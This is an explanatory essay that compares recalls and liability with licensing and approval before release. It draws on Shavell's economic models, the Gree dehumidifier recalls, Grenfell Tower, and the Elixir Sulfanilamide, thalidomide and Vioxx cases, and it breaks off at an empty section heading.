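# Why recalls suit consumer appliances and may fail for catastrophic technologies

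## Two ways of controlling a dangerous product

A company in the United States can sell a dehumidifier without first asking any federal agency to approve its safety. If the dehumidifier turns out to overheat, the manufacturer recalls it, as the Chinese firm Gree did after its machines caught fire in American homes. A company that builds a nuclear reactor must give evidence that it is safe to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that oversees civilian nuclear power, and obtain a licence before starting it.

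Correction after the fact is any control applied once harm or a defect has appeared. The most familiar form is the recall, in which a manufacturer repairs, replaces, refunds or withdraws a product it has already sold. An aviation authority also corrects after the fact when it grounds an airliner following a crash, as does a court when it orders a liable firm to compensate the people it injured. Prevention before release is any requirement that a maker or operator must meet before the product goes into use. In certification, an authority confirms that a design, such as a new type of airliner, meets a set of standards. In licensing, an authority permits a particular party to do a particular thing, such as run a reactor on a given site, and it can attach conditions to the licence or refuse it. Approval of medicines and mandatory testing are also forms of prevention.

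Many risky products face both kinds of control. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, give the example of American medicines. A manufacturer must run specified tests before the Food and Drug Administration licenses a drug, and it remains liable for injuries the drug causes afterwards. So the practical question is usually how much each kind of control can contribute.

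Liability makes firms pay only after someone is hurt, but economists value it mainly for preventing accidents, because a firm that expects to pay for them has a reason to avoid them. It is a poor way to compensate victims, since ordinary insurance does so far more cheaply. Shavell (2008) concludes in *Liability for Accidents* that if nobody needed the incentive, it would be best to abolish liability and rely on insurance. Strict liability requires an injurer to pay for any harm it causes, while the more common negligence rule requires payment only if the injurer took less care than the courts require.

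### What decides between liability and regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, examines when a society should rely on the threat of lawsuits and when it should regulate directly. He names four things that matter: whether the firm or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

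The first three fit into a small model, which Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, sets out. A firm spends an amount x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. Society does best when the firm chooses x to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x) · h

A firm that faces only liability minimises something else. Let y be its assets and q the probability that its victims sue. Its own expected cost is

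x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is whichever is smaller, the harm or the assets. The two expressions match only if a suit is certain and the assets cover the harm. Otherwise the firm takes too little care. Once the harm exceeds y, making the accident worse has no further effect on the firm's behaviour at all.

The regulator has a different problem. It knows roughly how harm varies across an industry but not which firms are more dangerous, so it sets one standard for all of them, suited to the average firm. Relatively safe firms then spend more on safety than they should, and unusually dangerous ones spend too little.

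Which handicap is worse depends partly on whether regulators or firms know more about the risk. Shavell's example of a risk best left to liability is a man chopping down a tree in his backyard, next to a neighbour's garage, because no agency could know as much as he does about the tree and the garage. But nobody needs local knowledge to see that driving fast past a school is dangerous, and understanding some risks takes medical, epidemiological or ecological expertise that a firm may lack. In an extension of the model, the regulator knows something about the danger that firms do not. If firms underestimate the danger, liability fails even when they are rich and certain to be sued, because they do not guard against harm they do not expect.

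Victims fail to sue for several reasons. The harm may be hard to trace, as when a lung cancer could have come from a workplace, from medical X-rays or from neither. It may appear decades later. Or it may be spread across so many people that none of them finds a lawsuit worthwhile. Courts can partly correct for this by multiplying the damages, provided the injurer can pay them. If only one injurer in four ever has to pay, Shavell notes, charging that one four times the harm restores the incentive to take care.

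Running costs favour liability over regulation, because society pays for lawsuits only after an accident, while a regulator checks compliance whether or not anyone comes to harm. Shavell (2012) finds that this gives the negligence rule a built-in advantage in enforcement costs. The lawsuits that do occur are expensive, and by the estimates Shavell cites, legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Liability still saves a lot of money for household goods, which come in great variety and mostly hurt nobody. The saving matters less for reactors, because there are few to inspect and each could do enormous damage.

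### The firm that cannot pay

Lawyers call an injurer "judgment-proof" when a court can find it liable but cannot collect the damages. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) applies the term to any party that cannot pay in full, including large companies. One of its examples is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage.

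A firm with assets of 10 million might run a plant that has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing an accident that costs 1 billion. The expected harm is 1 million a year, but the firm can lose no more than its 10 million, so its own expected loss is only 10,000 a year. Safety equipment that eliminated the risk for 200,000 a year would bring society a net gain of 800,000 a year. The firm, however, would be spending 200,000 to save 10,000, so it would decline the equipment even if it judged the risk correctly and acted rationally.

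The same calculation also distorts the firm's decision about whether to run the plant. If no safety equipment existed and the plant earned 500,000 a year, the firm would run it even though the expected harm would be twice the earnings.

Compulsory insurance could address this problem. The firm will not buy full cover voluntarily, because a fair premium would be 1 million a year, and 990,000 of that would pay for losses it would never have borne. If the law requires the firm to buy full cover, it must weigh the whole expected harm, and it will close a plant that is not worth its risks. Whether it also runs the plant carefully depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer that can see the safety equipment will cut the premium for a firm that installs it. But if safety depends on something harder to observe, such as how well the operators are trained, the premium stays the same whatever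 the firm does. A fully insured firm may then take less care than an uninsured one, which would risk losing its own assets.

A legal minimum on assets has a different drawback, which Shavell (2005) weighs against its benefits in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. It can exclude firms that have few assets but whose activity is worthwhile. For example, a chemical plant might be capable of causing several million dollars of damage but be so unlikely to have an accident that its expected harm is only $100,000. An owner able and willing to pay that $100,000 should be allowed to operate, but an asset requirement could exclude him.

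Direct regulation avoids the problem of firms being unable to pay for the harm they cause, because a firm must take the precaution before it may operate, whatever its assets. But as Shavell observes, a firm that meets the safety standard still does not bear the harm that remains, so it may run a plant that society would be better off without. A licensing authority can prevent this by refusing the licence, if it has the power and competence to judge whether the activity is worth its risks.

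### Using both together

Shavell concludes that a society should usually combine regulation and liability. The regulator sets a minimum level of care, and the threat of liability pushes the more dangerous firms to exceed it. Because liability also makes firms take more care, the best minimum is lower than it would be under regulation alone.

Shavell illustrates this with firms whose potential harms are spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000. With regulation alone, the best rule requires every firm to spend $86.12 on care. The table gives the results for three levels of assets and three probabilities of a suit.

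| Assets of each firm | Chance of a suit | Better if used alone | Best standard if used together | Firms whose care the standard raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Those that could do less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Those that could do less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All of them |

In the bottom row, the threat of liability is too weak to make any firm exceed the standard, so adding it to regulation achieves nothing. Shavell proves that, in general, regulation alone does as well as the combination if assets or the odds of a suit are low enough. Summaries that stop at "joint use is best" omit this result, which is the one relevant to catastrophes. For a firm with 10 million in assets that could cause 1 billion in harm, the threat of liability is much weaker than in any case in the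 table.

Other economists support using regulation and lawsuits together for a different reason. Kolstad and colleagues assume that firms can pay damages and that victims do sue, but a firm must choose its precautions without knowing what level of care a judge will later demand, so it may do too much or too little. Their example of severe uncertainty is a new technology, genetic engineering, where early accidents would happen before anyone had settled what reasonable care was. A minimum standard set in advance can correct some of this. Schwartzstein and Shleifer are less committed to combining the two. Regulators and courts both make mistakes, and in their model it can be efficient for regulation to replace lawsuits entirely when the activity is worth more to society than the harm that too little precaution might cause.

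Shavell also tentatively suggests that actual practice roughly follows his theory, since society leaves harm from falling trees to the courts but regulates hazards such as nuclear accidents and asbestos. He grants that the fit is very approximate and that interest groups also shape regulation. This fit is weak evidence that existing rules are right. The model is more useful for identifying the conditions under which liability would work.

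### House fires, floods and wars

The model leaves out recalls. In it, a firm may have an accident and may pay for it, but nobody learns from the accident and withdraws the remaining products. In a recall, the first few failures reveal a defect, and the manufacturer then removes it from all the units that have not yet failed. Whether relying on recalls is worthwhile depends on how bad those first failures are compared with the ones the recall prevents.

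Recalls suit appliances that can cause house fires. A fire can destroy a house and kill the people in it, but it rarely does much more, and there are so many fires every year that even the worst hardly changes the total damage. An insurer that has seen ten thousand fires can roughly predict next year's losses, and an investigator who has traced twenty fires to the same model of appliance has good reason to suspect a defect.

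Losses from floods and wars are heavy-tailed, meaning that the few largest events account for much or most of the total. A river may flood the same cellars most springs and the whole town once in a century. The two world wars account for a very large share of all war deaths in the twentieth century, though most wars kill comparatively few people. Past experience is a bad guide to such losses because thirty years of flood records, for example, may not include the rare flood that causes much of the damage. The average loss over those years will then be misleadingly low.

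A hazard's group depends largely on whether a failure can spread. House fires belonged in the other group in cities built of timber, where one fire could burn down a district.

Both kinds of correction work less well when losses from accidents are heavy-tailed. A run of small accidents no longer shows that the next will be small, so waiting to see how a product behaves is a gamble that the worst accident will not come early. The rare accident that accounts for most of the losses is also the one most likely to cost more than the firm owns, so a company that could pay for every accident it has had may still be unable to pay the damages from that one.

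### Five questions for any product

The answers to five questions determine how well correction will work for a product such as a medicine, an airliner or an AI model.

1. How large can one failure be? The worst plausible case matters here more than the typical one, for the reason that floods illustrate.

2. How many failures occur before anyone acts? A fire is obvious the same day, though it may take dozens of fires in different towns before someone connects them. A cancer that appears after twenty years gives no warning while people are still using the product.

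3. How fast and how fully can someone stop its use? Announcing a recall is easy. What protects people is the correction rate, the share of recalled units that owners or manufacturers in fact repair, replace, refund or destroy.

4. Can anyone undo the harm? Harm is irreversible if stopping or withdrawing its source does not undo it. By that definition every death is irreversible, including a death in a house fire, so the answer has to be read together with the size of the failure. The worst position is one in which the damage goes on growing after the product has gone.

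5. Can the injurer pay? If it cannot, the threat of liability will not have made it careful beforehand, and the victims or the public will bear whatever its assets and insurance do not cover.

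## Household appliances: the Gree dehumidifier recalls

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), an independent agency that Congress created in 1972, oversees the safety of most household goods in the United States. It covers products from toys to off-road vehicles, and its 2020 budget of $132.5 million was enough for 539 full-time employees, according to *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. An agency of that size could not examine every new toaster before it went on sale, and the law does not require it to.

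### From sale to recall

Most products need no approval before sale, but many follow a voluntary standard, which a private standards body writes with advice from industry, consumer groups and government. The Commission can also issue compulsory safety rules, which cover more than 250 products, but Congress has made new ones hard to issue. The Commission may not impose a rule if a voluntary standard would reduce the risk enough and most firms would follow it. Since 1981 it has also had to weigh a rule's costs against its benefits and show that no less burdensome rule would work. GAO counted 35 compulsory standards that the Commission completed between 2016 and 2020, none of which went through the 1981 procedure.

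Children's products are an exception. A 2008 law requires independent testing for most of them and limits the lead they may contain, so recalls are no longer the only protection. One section of the law is named after Danny Keysar, a sixteen-month-old boy who had died in a recalled portable crib, according to *Recall Reality* (2024), a report by Kids In Danger, the charity his parents founded.

Once a product is on sale, the Commission relies heavily on firms to report their own defects. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to inform the Commission "immediately" when they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a defect could create a substantial hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. Regulations define "immediately" as within 24 hours, according to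 Chung, Cercone and Morrell's *Executives Sentenced Under CPSA for Not Reporting Product Hazards*. The Commission also learns of dangerous products from hospitals and consumer complaints.

Commission staff then open a case, examine the evidence and make a preliminary determination of whether the product has a defect that creates a substantial hazard. If they find that it does, they negotiate a corrective action plan with the firm. The plan sets out how to warn the public and whether owners will get a repair, a replacement or a refund. After the public notice, the firm is supposed to report its progress every month, and staff check, for example, that shops have taken the product off their shelves. A firm that is ready to recall at once can use a "Fast Track" programme and skip the preliminary determination.

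Almost every recall is voluntary. The Commission can order one only after offering the firm an administrative hearing, and the firm can then challenge the order in federal court. By 2020 the Commission had brought only six such cases in a decade. Most took more than a year, and one took almost seven. A product can stay on sale during the case unless a court stops it. Negotiation is quicker, but staff needed more than three months just to reach the preliminary determination in 78 of the 131 cases that ended in a voluntary recall or similar action between 2016 and 2019. Before the Commission can warn people in the meantime, Section 6(b) of the Act requires it to let the firm comment on the accuracy of the information.

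### Fourteen months from the video to the recall

Gree Electric Appliances, based in Zhuhai, China, made dehumidifiers that American shops sold under thirteen brand names, including Frigidaire, GE and Kenmore. On July 26, 2012, the chief executive of Gree USA, which imported the dehumidifiers, saw a video of one burning and sent it to a manager at Gree's Hong Kong company, according to a court filing by the U.S. Department of Justice (2021).

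The machines' compressors could overheat, and the plastic around them would then burn because it did not meet the fire-resistance standards of UL, a private American certification organisation. The filing by the U.S. Department of Justice (2021) describes a meeting that September at which the Hong Kong manager said that Gree's headquarters wanted to delay a recall for six to nine months to protect sales. He expected few fires in that time because the weather would be cooler. He also urged the Americans not to have the machines tested, because a test would show that the plastic was below standard.

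The head of Gree USA did not accept this at first. In an email to the chairperson of the parent company, he warned that a recall could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but said Gree USA would go to the government alone if the parent did not agree to one. Nobody replied, and he did not carry out the threat. More reports of fires arrived in October, despite the cooler weather. A testing company confirmed the overheating in November, and a lawyer advised him to report the fires at once. In January the firm's insurer recommended a report and a recall.

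Gree made its first report on March 14, 2013, nearly eight months after the video and about six months after the meeting. Gree mentioned fires in the report but not the defects that caused them. Gree USA sold retailers at least 87,000 defective machines from September 2012 through April 2013, based on the sum of the monthly figures in the filing. That is only about 3.5% of the number Gree eventually recalled. The silence probably did more harm by leaving the owners of well over a million other machines without a warning.

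At the end of April, Gree sent the Commission a fuller report that listed nineteen fires but said the company had not concluded that the machines needed a recall. Gree changed its mind in July, and the recall followed on September 12. Owners waited almost fourteen months for a warning, and the Commission knew about the fires for nearly six of those months. The 24-hour rule could have shortened only the delay before the Commission knew, because a report does not start a recall by itself.

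The dehumidifiers were also subject to a form of prevention before release, safety certification, but it failed. Retailers wanted machines that met UL standards, and from 2010 until at least September 2012 Gree imported its dehumidifiers with certifications that they met them. CPSC later charged that Gree had sold machines with the UL mark knowing that they did not meet the flammability standard, and that it had changed the design to fix the overheating without reporting the change. A small independent check might have caught the problem. In April 2013 testers examined four machines, made over three years, and found that their plastic did not meet the standard. Independent testers would have had to choose the machines themselves, though, since a firm willing to misuse a safety mark could also have supplied good samples.

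### Fires after the recall

The first recall covered 2.2 million dehumidifiers. An expansion in January 2014 brought the total to about 2.5 million in the United States, with another 55,000 in Canada. The Commission announced the recall again in May 2014 and in November 2016, because people were still using the machines and reports of fires kept coming in. The figures below come from Gree's second report to the Commission, CPSC's *Gree Reannounces Dehumidifier Recall Due to Serious Fire and Burn Hazards* (2014) and CPSC's *Gree Reannounces Dehumidifier Recall Following 450 Fires* (2016).

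| Date | Machines covered | Fires reported so far | Property damage reported so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2013 (report to the Commission) | 1.84 million | 19 | not given |
| September 2013 (first recall) | 2.2 million | 46 | $2.15 million |
| May 2014 (second announcement) | 2.5 million | 121 | nearly $4.5 million |
| November 2016 (third announcement) | 2.5 million | about 450 | more than $19 million |

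The Commission learned of about 400 of the 450 fires after the first recall. Some may have happened before it, since publicity prompts people to report old incidents, but a rise that large is hard to explain unless many owners had kept their machines plugged in.

A later CPSC warning lists four people who died in house fires that recalled Gree dehumidifiers may have caused. One died in Ohio in 2016, one in Iowa in 2022 and two in Missouri in 2022. Three of the four deaths possibly linked to the dehumidifiers therefore came more than eight years after the first recall.

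The 2016 figures work out to 1.8 reported fires per 10,000 machines and about $42,000 of damage per fire. Both estimates are rough, because owners do not report every fire and the Commission's later warning repeats the 2016 totals of 450 fires and $19 million in damage, even though it also lists the deaths in 2022. The true fire rate is therefore probably higher.

In August 2023 Gree recalled 1.56 million dehumidifiers, separate from the first 2.5 million. Shops had sold them between 2011 and 2014, so the recall came about nine years after the last sales. CPSC's *Gree Recalls 1.56 Million Dehumidifiers Due to Fire and Burn Hazards* lists at least 23 fires, 688 cases of overheating and $168,000 in damage. That is about 0.15 fires per 10,000 machines, less than a tenth of the rate in the first group, and about $7,300 in damage per fire. A defect that causes so few fires takes longer to distinguish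 from ordinary accidents, although each year of delay also does less damage.

### Why Gree had a reason to wait

The threat of lawsuits did not make Gree act promptly, even though Gree met most of the conditions under which Shavell expects liability to work. It was a large company that could pay, and investigators can often trace a house fire to the appliance that started it. Owners did sue, and Chung and colleagues report that Gree's late notice to the Commission has played an important part in those lawsuits.

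The cost of refunds may explain why. The machines sold for between $110 and $400. Refunding every owner at even the lowest price would have cost $275 million, compared with $19 million of reported property damage. Claims for deaths, injuries and unreported fires would narrow the gap, but a firm that expected to pay only for burned property would save money by keeping quiet. This is a good reason for the law to punish failure to report as an offense separate from the fires.

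A company has little financial reason to run a recall well, because finding more owners raises its costs. Gree had to pay only the owners who came forward, so if a fifth of all owners did, its minimum bill would fall from $275 million to $55 million.

Gree's punishment was slow but severe. In 2016 it agreed to a civil penalty of $15.45 million. In 2021 the parent company and its Hong Kong affiliate accepted a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it keeps to certain terms. They agreed to a $91 million penalty and to compensate fire victims who had not yet been paid, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Gree Appliance Companies Charged*. Gree USA pleaded guilty, and its $500,000 fine was part of the $91 million. That total was nearly five times the reported property damage. It was also more than twice the $39 million that the Gree companies received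 for all their U.S. dehumidifier sales between September 2012 and April 2013, including sound units, so on these figures the delay was unprofitable.

Prosecutors also charged two Gree USA executives. In November 2023 a jury convicted Charley Loh, the chief executive, and Simon Chu, the chief administrative officer, of failing to report the defect and of conspiring to defraud the Commission, but acquitted them of wire fraud. In June 2025 a judge sentenced Loh to 40 months in prison and Chu to 38. They were the first executives to face criminal charges under the Act for failing to report, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Corporate Executives Sentenced to Federal Prison for Failing to Report Defective Dehumidifiers*. Peter Feldman, then the Commission's acting chairman, promised "a hard line" against executives who endanger families.

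The government had asked for terms of up to ten years. Courthouse News reports that the judge refused, and that a defence lawyer complained of a two-tiered justice system in which the Chinese parent got a deal while its American partners went to prison. The 2012 emails give the complaint some support, because the pressure to delay came from the parent and Loh had argued against it. But he and Chu kept selling the machines for months after they knew of the defects. Both have appealed, according to Cooley's *First Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025), though Chung and colleagues mention an appeal by only one of them.

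Such cases are rare, which weakens the deterrent. GAO counted 59 civil penalties in the ten years to 2019 and dated the Commission's most recent criminal case to 2011. Another followed in April 2026, when Royal Sovereign, a New Jersey company, was fined $8 million for failing to report defective air conditioners, according to 100percentbronx's *New Jersey Company Sentenced for Failing to Report Dangerously Defective Air Conditioners* (2026). The company had sold about 33,000 of them, which were allegedly linked to more than 40 fires and one death. That would be about twelve fires per 10,000 machines, nearly seven times the rate for Gree's first recall.

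### How many recalled products owners return or repair

The Commission judges recalls by their correction rate. At a 2017 workshop, its staff reported an overall rate of 65% for 865 closed cases from fiscal years 2014 to 2016 (Williams, 2018, *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report*).

The correction rate combines stock in warehouses and shops with products in people's homes. Unsold stock is easy to correct because the firm or the retailer knows where it is. For example, a firm might recall 100,000 heaters, 60,000 of them still unsold. If it retrieves all the unsold heaters but only 5,000 of the 40,000 in homes, the correction rate is 65%, even though only one owner in eight has responded.

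Correction rates for products in homes are much lower. CPSC's *Recall Notification Technology* (2012), a staff study of 32 recalls of cribs and strollers, found that firms had corrected an average of 15% of the units sold to consumers. The staff estimated that only 6.3 million of the 13 million units were still in use, since children outgrow cribs and strollers. Adjusting for this raised the average to 20%. For children's products recalled in 2022, Kids In Danger found that firms had corrected 22% of the units consumers had and 46% of all units.

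The 22% average comes from an incomplete sample. Kids In Danger asked the Commission for progress reports on 96 recalls and received only 34 that were complete enough to use. Firms had used section 6(b) to keep the data on another 23 recalls from the public. These recalls, which included one of 2.2 million baby rockers, were on average the largest and had the most incidents, so the 22% figure is weak evidence about the recalls that matter most.

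The charity also concludes that the other 78% of products are still with consumers, which is an overstatement because some families will have thrown the product away. GAO criticizes the correction rate for the same reason. A parent who hears that a toy from a fast-food meal is dangerous will probably throw it away rather than send it back for a replacement, and the toy then counts as uncorrected even though the hazard is gone. GAO recommended that the Commission add other measures, such as how many owners received a direct notice. The Commission's own definition of effectiveness, in CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness*, already includes reducing the hazard and informing consumers as well as getting them to act. Any correction rate can understate a recall's success by leaving out products that people threw away, although the overall rate can also overstate it by including warehouse stock.

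Many owners never hear about a recall. In the crib and stroller study, firms sent letters to the buyers of about 7% of the units and telephoned the buyers of about 5%, probably because they did not know who the rest were. Most recalls depended on websites, news coverage and posters in shops. A home-shopping retailer that had its customers' details reported a response rate of 60%. After American rules required manufacturers to include a postage-paid registration card with each child car seat, the share of seats that parents registered rose from 3% to 27%, but the repair rate for recalled seats rose only from 13.8% to 21.5%.

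Other people hear of a recall and decide it is not worth the trouble. British research from 2000, which the Commission's staff cite, found response rates below 10% for items that cost less than £10 and 44 to 51% for more expensive ones. A dehumidifier is expensive enough to be worth a refund, but owners had to check the model number, and sometimes the date code, against a long list covering thirteen brands.

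The Commission does not always monitor recalls closely either. A quarter of the firms in GAO's analysis had sent in fewer than half of their monthly reports. Staff were supposed to make more checks on riskier recalls, but they made 20 checks on a recall of 1,807 products with two injuries and only 15 on a recall of 217,633 products with 115 injuries.

### Why a poor correction rate can be tolerable

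If four in five owners ignored a recall of Gree's machines, some two million would remain in use. Society can tolerate this because the failures are small and independent. Each refund removes the risk from one machine whatever the other owners do, so the expected loss is roughly the number of machines still in use times the chance that one catches fire times the average damage per fire. If a fifth of owners respond, the recall prevents about a fifth of the later fires. The rest happen one at a time over many years, and fire brigades and insurers can handle them along with other house fires.

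This reasoning is about total losses, so it doesn't help a family whose house burns down. Small losses also add up, and CPSC estimates that deaths, injuries and property damage from consumer product incidents cost the United States more than $1 trillion a year. But for products like these, even a bad recall does some good, and a better one always does more. If a single machine could destroy a city, however, retrieving half a million and leaving two million in use would achieve very little.

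### Grenfell Tower

Early on June 14, 2017, a fire started in a fridge-freezer in a fourth-floor flat of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block in west London. It killed 72 people, compared with the four deaths that may have involved Gree's recalled dehumidifiers.

Firefighters put out the fire in the kitchen, but flames had already spread through the window to the building's exterior cladding. Contractors had fitted the cladding panels during a recent refurbishment. The panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, and the fire climbed to the top of the tower in about twenty minutes. For much of the first two hours, the fire service told residents who called to stay in their flats. This was the standard advice for British tower blocks, because walls and floors were supposed to keep a fire inside the flat where it began.

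Anyone who relies on recalls for appliances makes a similar assumption. The figure of $42,000 per fire for Gree's dehumidifiers depends on the buildings where they burned as well as on the machines. The same appliance fire could cause a few thousand dollars of damage in one building and kill dozens of people in another, and a manufacturer does not know where its products will end up.

Better recalls would probably not have prevented the disaster. The British government investigated the fridge-freezer model involved and concluded in 2018 that it did not need a recall. The cladding was the more dangerous product, and it should have been rejected before anyone fitted it to the tower.

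The Grenfell fire is a weak argument for licensing refrigerators, because there are millions of them, nearly all of their fires stay small, and regulators can remove the danger by controlling the materials on tall buildings, which are far fewer. But the fire does show that appliance recalls are adequate only where well-enforced building rules keep a fire in one kitchen from reaching everyone else in the block.

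## Medicines: how recall gave way to approval before sale

In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide. Doctors prescribed the drug for streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as tablets and powder. The company's chief chemist, Harold Cole Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, named it Elixir Sulfanilamide and sent out 633 shipments.

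Diethylene glycol is a poison that destroys the kidneys. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the Food and Drug Administration's account of the case, reports that nobody at Massengill had tested the mixture for toxicity and that the law did not require anyone to. The elixir killed more than 100 people in 15 states that September and October. Many were children with sore throats. They were ill for one to three weeks before they died, and doctors had no antidote to give them.

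### A recall that recovered nearly everything

The first shipments left in early September. On October 11 doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported several deaths to the American Medical Association. Its laboratory identified the poison and warned the public through newspapers and radio. The FDA heard of the deaths on October 14. By then Massengill had telegraphed more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors to ask for the product back, without mentioning that it was lethal. The FDA made the company send a second message that mentioned the danger.

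The agency then put almost its entire field force of 239 inspectors and chemists on the search. They checked 20,000 sales slips in one establishment. They also tracked down the firm's 200 salesmen. One, in Texas, gave them the information they needed only after state authorities had jailed him. Many buyers were hard to identify. One prescription in East St. Louis was for "Betty Jane, 9 months old". A woman in the same city said she had destroyed her bottle, but when the inspector pressed her she said she had thrown it out of the window, and he found it unbroken in the alley. In South Carolina an inspector found a bottle on a dead man's grave, where his family had left his medicines according to local custom.

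The searchers recovered 234 gallons and 1 pint of the 240 gallons that Massengill had distributed. This correction rate of 97.6% is far above the usual rate for household goods, but it is based on volume and includes stock that druggists had not yet sold. A druggist in Georgia returned a gallon with 12 ounces missing. The recall recovered more than 90% of that gallon, but three people had bought the missing elixir and two of them had died. Across the country, patients drank the 47 pints that nobody recovered, and more than two people died for every pint consumed.

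Even this recall had a weak legal basis, because selling a poisonous medicine was not a crime. The FDA could seize the product only because Massengill had misbranded it as an "elixir", which implied a solution in alcohol, when it contained no alcohol. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, the name was the company's only breach of the law. Ballentine observes that if the product had been labelled a "solution", the agency would have had no authority to ensure its recovery, and many more people would probably have died. The firm's owner denied responsibility, saying that "there was no error in the manufacture of the product".

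Giving the FDA a proper power to recall dangerous medicines would have fixed the problem with the label, but it would not have saved anyone who drank the elixir before October 11. A few simple animal tests would have saved them, and medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys. Before the deaths, a bill to replace the weak 1906 food and drug law had stalled in Congress. It passed in 1938, with a new section requiring evidence of safety before sale.

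### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

The 1938 law still left large gaps, which Congress narrowed in 1962. The table draws on Peltzman's work and Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*.

| | Before 1938 | 1938 law | 1962 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a firm must show before selling a new drug | Nothing | That it is safe | That it is safe and that it works |
| If the FDA does not act | The firm can sell | The firm can sell after a set period, at most 180 days | The firm cannot sell |
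| Tests on people | No federal control | Almost no federal control | The FDA sees the plan first and can stop the tests, and subjects must consent |

Thalidomide, a sedative, prompted the second law. European women who had taken it in pregnancy gave birth to deformed babies. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had kept it off the American market because she thought its testing inadequate. Under the 1938 law, though, a firm could give an unapproved drug to doctors for research, and the doctors did not have to tell patients that it was experimental. Doctors received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets this way and gave them to about 20,000 patients, 624 of whom were reportedly pregnant. Ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken these tablets in the first three months of pregnancy.

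The requirement to prove that a drug works grew out of hearings that Senator Estes Kefauver began in 1959 on complaints that firms charged high prices for new drugs of doubtful value. Thalidomide later gave his bill the support it had lacked. The 1962 law was therefore meant both to keep money from being wasted on ineffective drugs and to prevent unsafe testing. Arguments about whether the law was worth its cost have often considered only the first aim.

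Compliance was expensive. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages to the FDA for a new product in 1938 and 430 pages for one in 1958. Its application for an anaesthetic in 1968 ran to about 72,000 pages in 167 volumes.

### Harm that has already happened when it appears

Thalidomide injured one family at a time, like a dehumidifier that catches fire. But a recall works much less well for a drug whose harm takes months to appear, because by then many other people have taken it, and a recall can't retrieve the doses they have swallowed.

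Suppose 1,000 women a month take such a drug early in pregnancy, and the damage becomes visible at birth, about six months later. By the time the first affected child is born, about 6,000 women will have taken it. Stopping sales that day would help none of them. If it took another year to connect the damage to the drug, 12,000 more women would have taken it.

Harm can also stay hidden because it looks like ordinary illness. In 1999 the FDA approved Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller made by Merck. The drug was easier on the stomach than older painkillers, but it raised the risk of heart attacks. A doctor had good reason to suspect the medicine when a child's kidneys failed after treatment for a sore throat, but not when a 67-year-old with arthritis had a heart attack.

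Clinical trials could easily miss the effect too. Most of the main trials that support FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. Among people who take this type of painkiller, roughly 8 to 12 in 1,000 have a heart attack each year. If a six-month trial gave the drug to 500 patients and a placebo to another 500, the placebo group would have two or three heart attacks on average. If the drug doubled the risk, the drug group would have four to six, and chance could easily explain the difference. In a trial three times as large, the placebo group would have about six to nine heart attacks and the drug group twelve to nineteen, which could still be due to chance.

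The first strong warning came in 2000, from a large trial in which patients on a high dose of Vioxx had five times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, so the difference might have arisen because naproxen protected the heart. Vioxx stayed on sale while researchers argued about this. A three-year trial of 2,586 patients made the matter much clearer by comparing Vioxx with a placebo. It found 45 cardiovascular events among patients on Vioxx and 25 among those on the placebo, a difference that became statistically significant only after 18 months. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after American pharmacies had filled about 107 million prescriptions.

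An analysis published in 2005, whose lead author worked in the FDA's drug safety office, estimated 88,000 to 140,000 excess cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Many of these were probably fatal. The estimate is an extrapolation and could be quite wrong. It multiplies the number of prescriptions by the risks seen in Merck's two trials. The same researchers found lower risks in the medical records of 1.4 million Californian painkiller users, and using those instead would cut the total by roughly half or more. Even then, a drug that had passed every test the law required would have harmed tens of thousands of people.

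Few approved drugs are withdrawn as Vioxx was, but many turn out to have risks that nobody knew about at approval. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) covers 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 32% needed a serious safety action. The 123 actions were 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label), 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. Fricker notes that the median time from approval to the first action was 4.2 years.

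*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2026) reports a much higher figure, 69%, but it covers only 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved on early evidence, and it includes less serious label changes. Of those drugs, 11.5% received a new boxed warning and 3.8% left the market for safety reasons. For new medicines in general, about a third is still the best estimate. Approval keeps out drugs whose dangers a trial can detect, but regulators still monitor the others and correct problems found after sale.

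### The cost of delay

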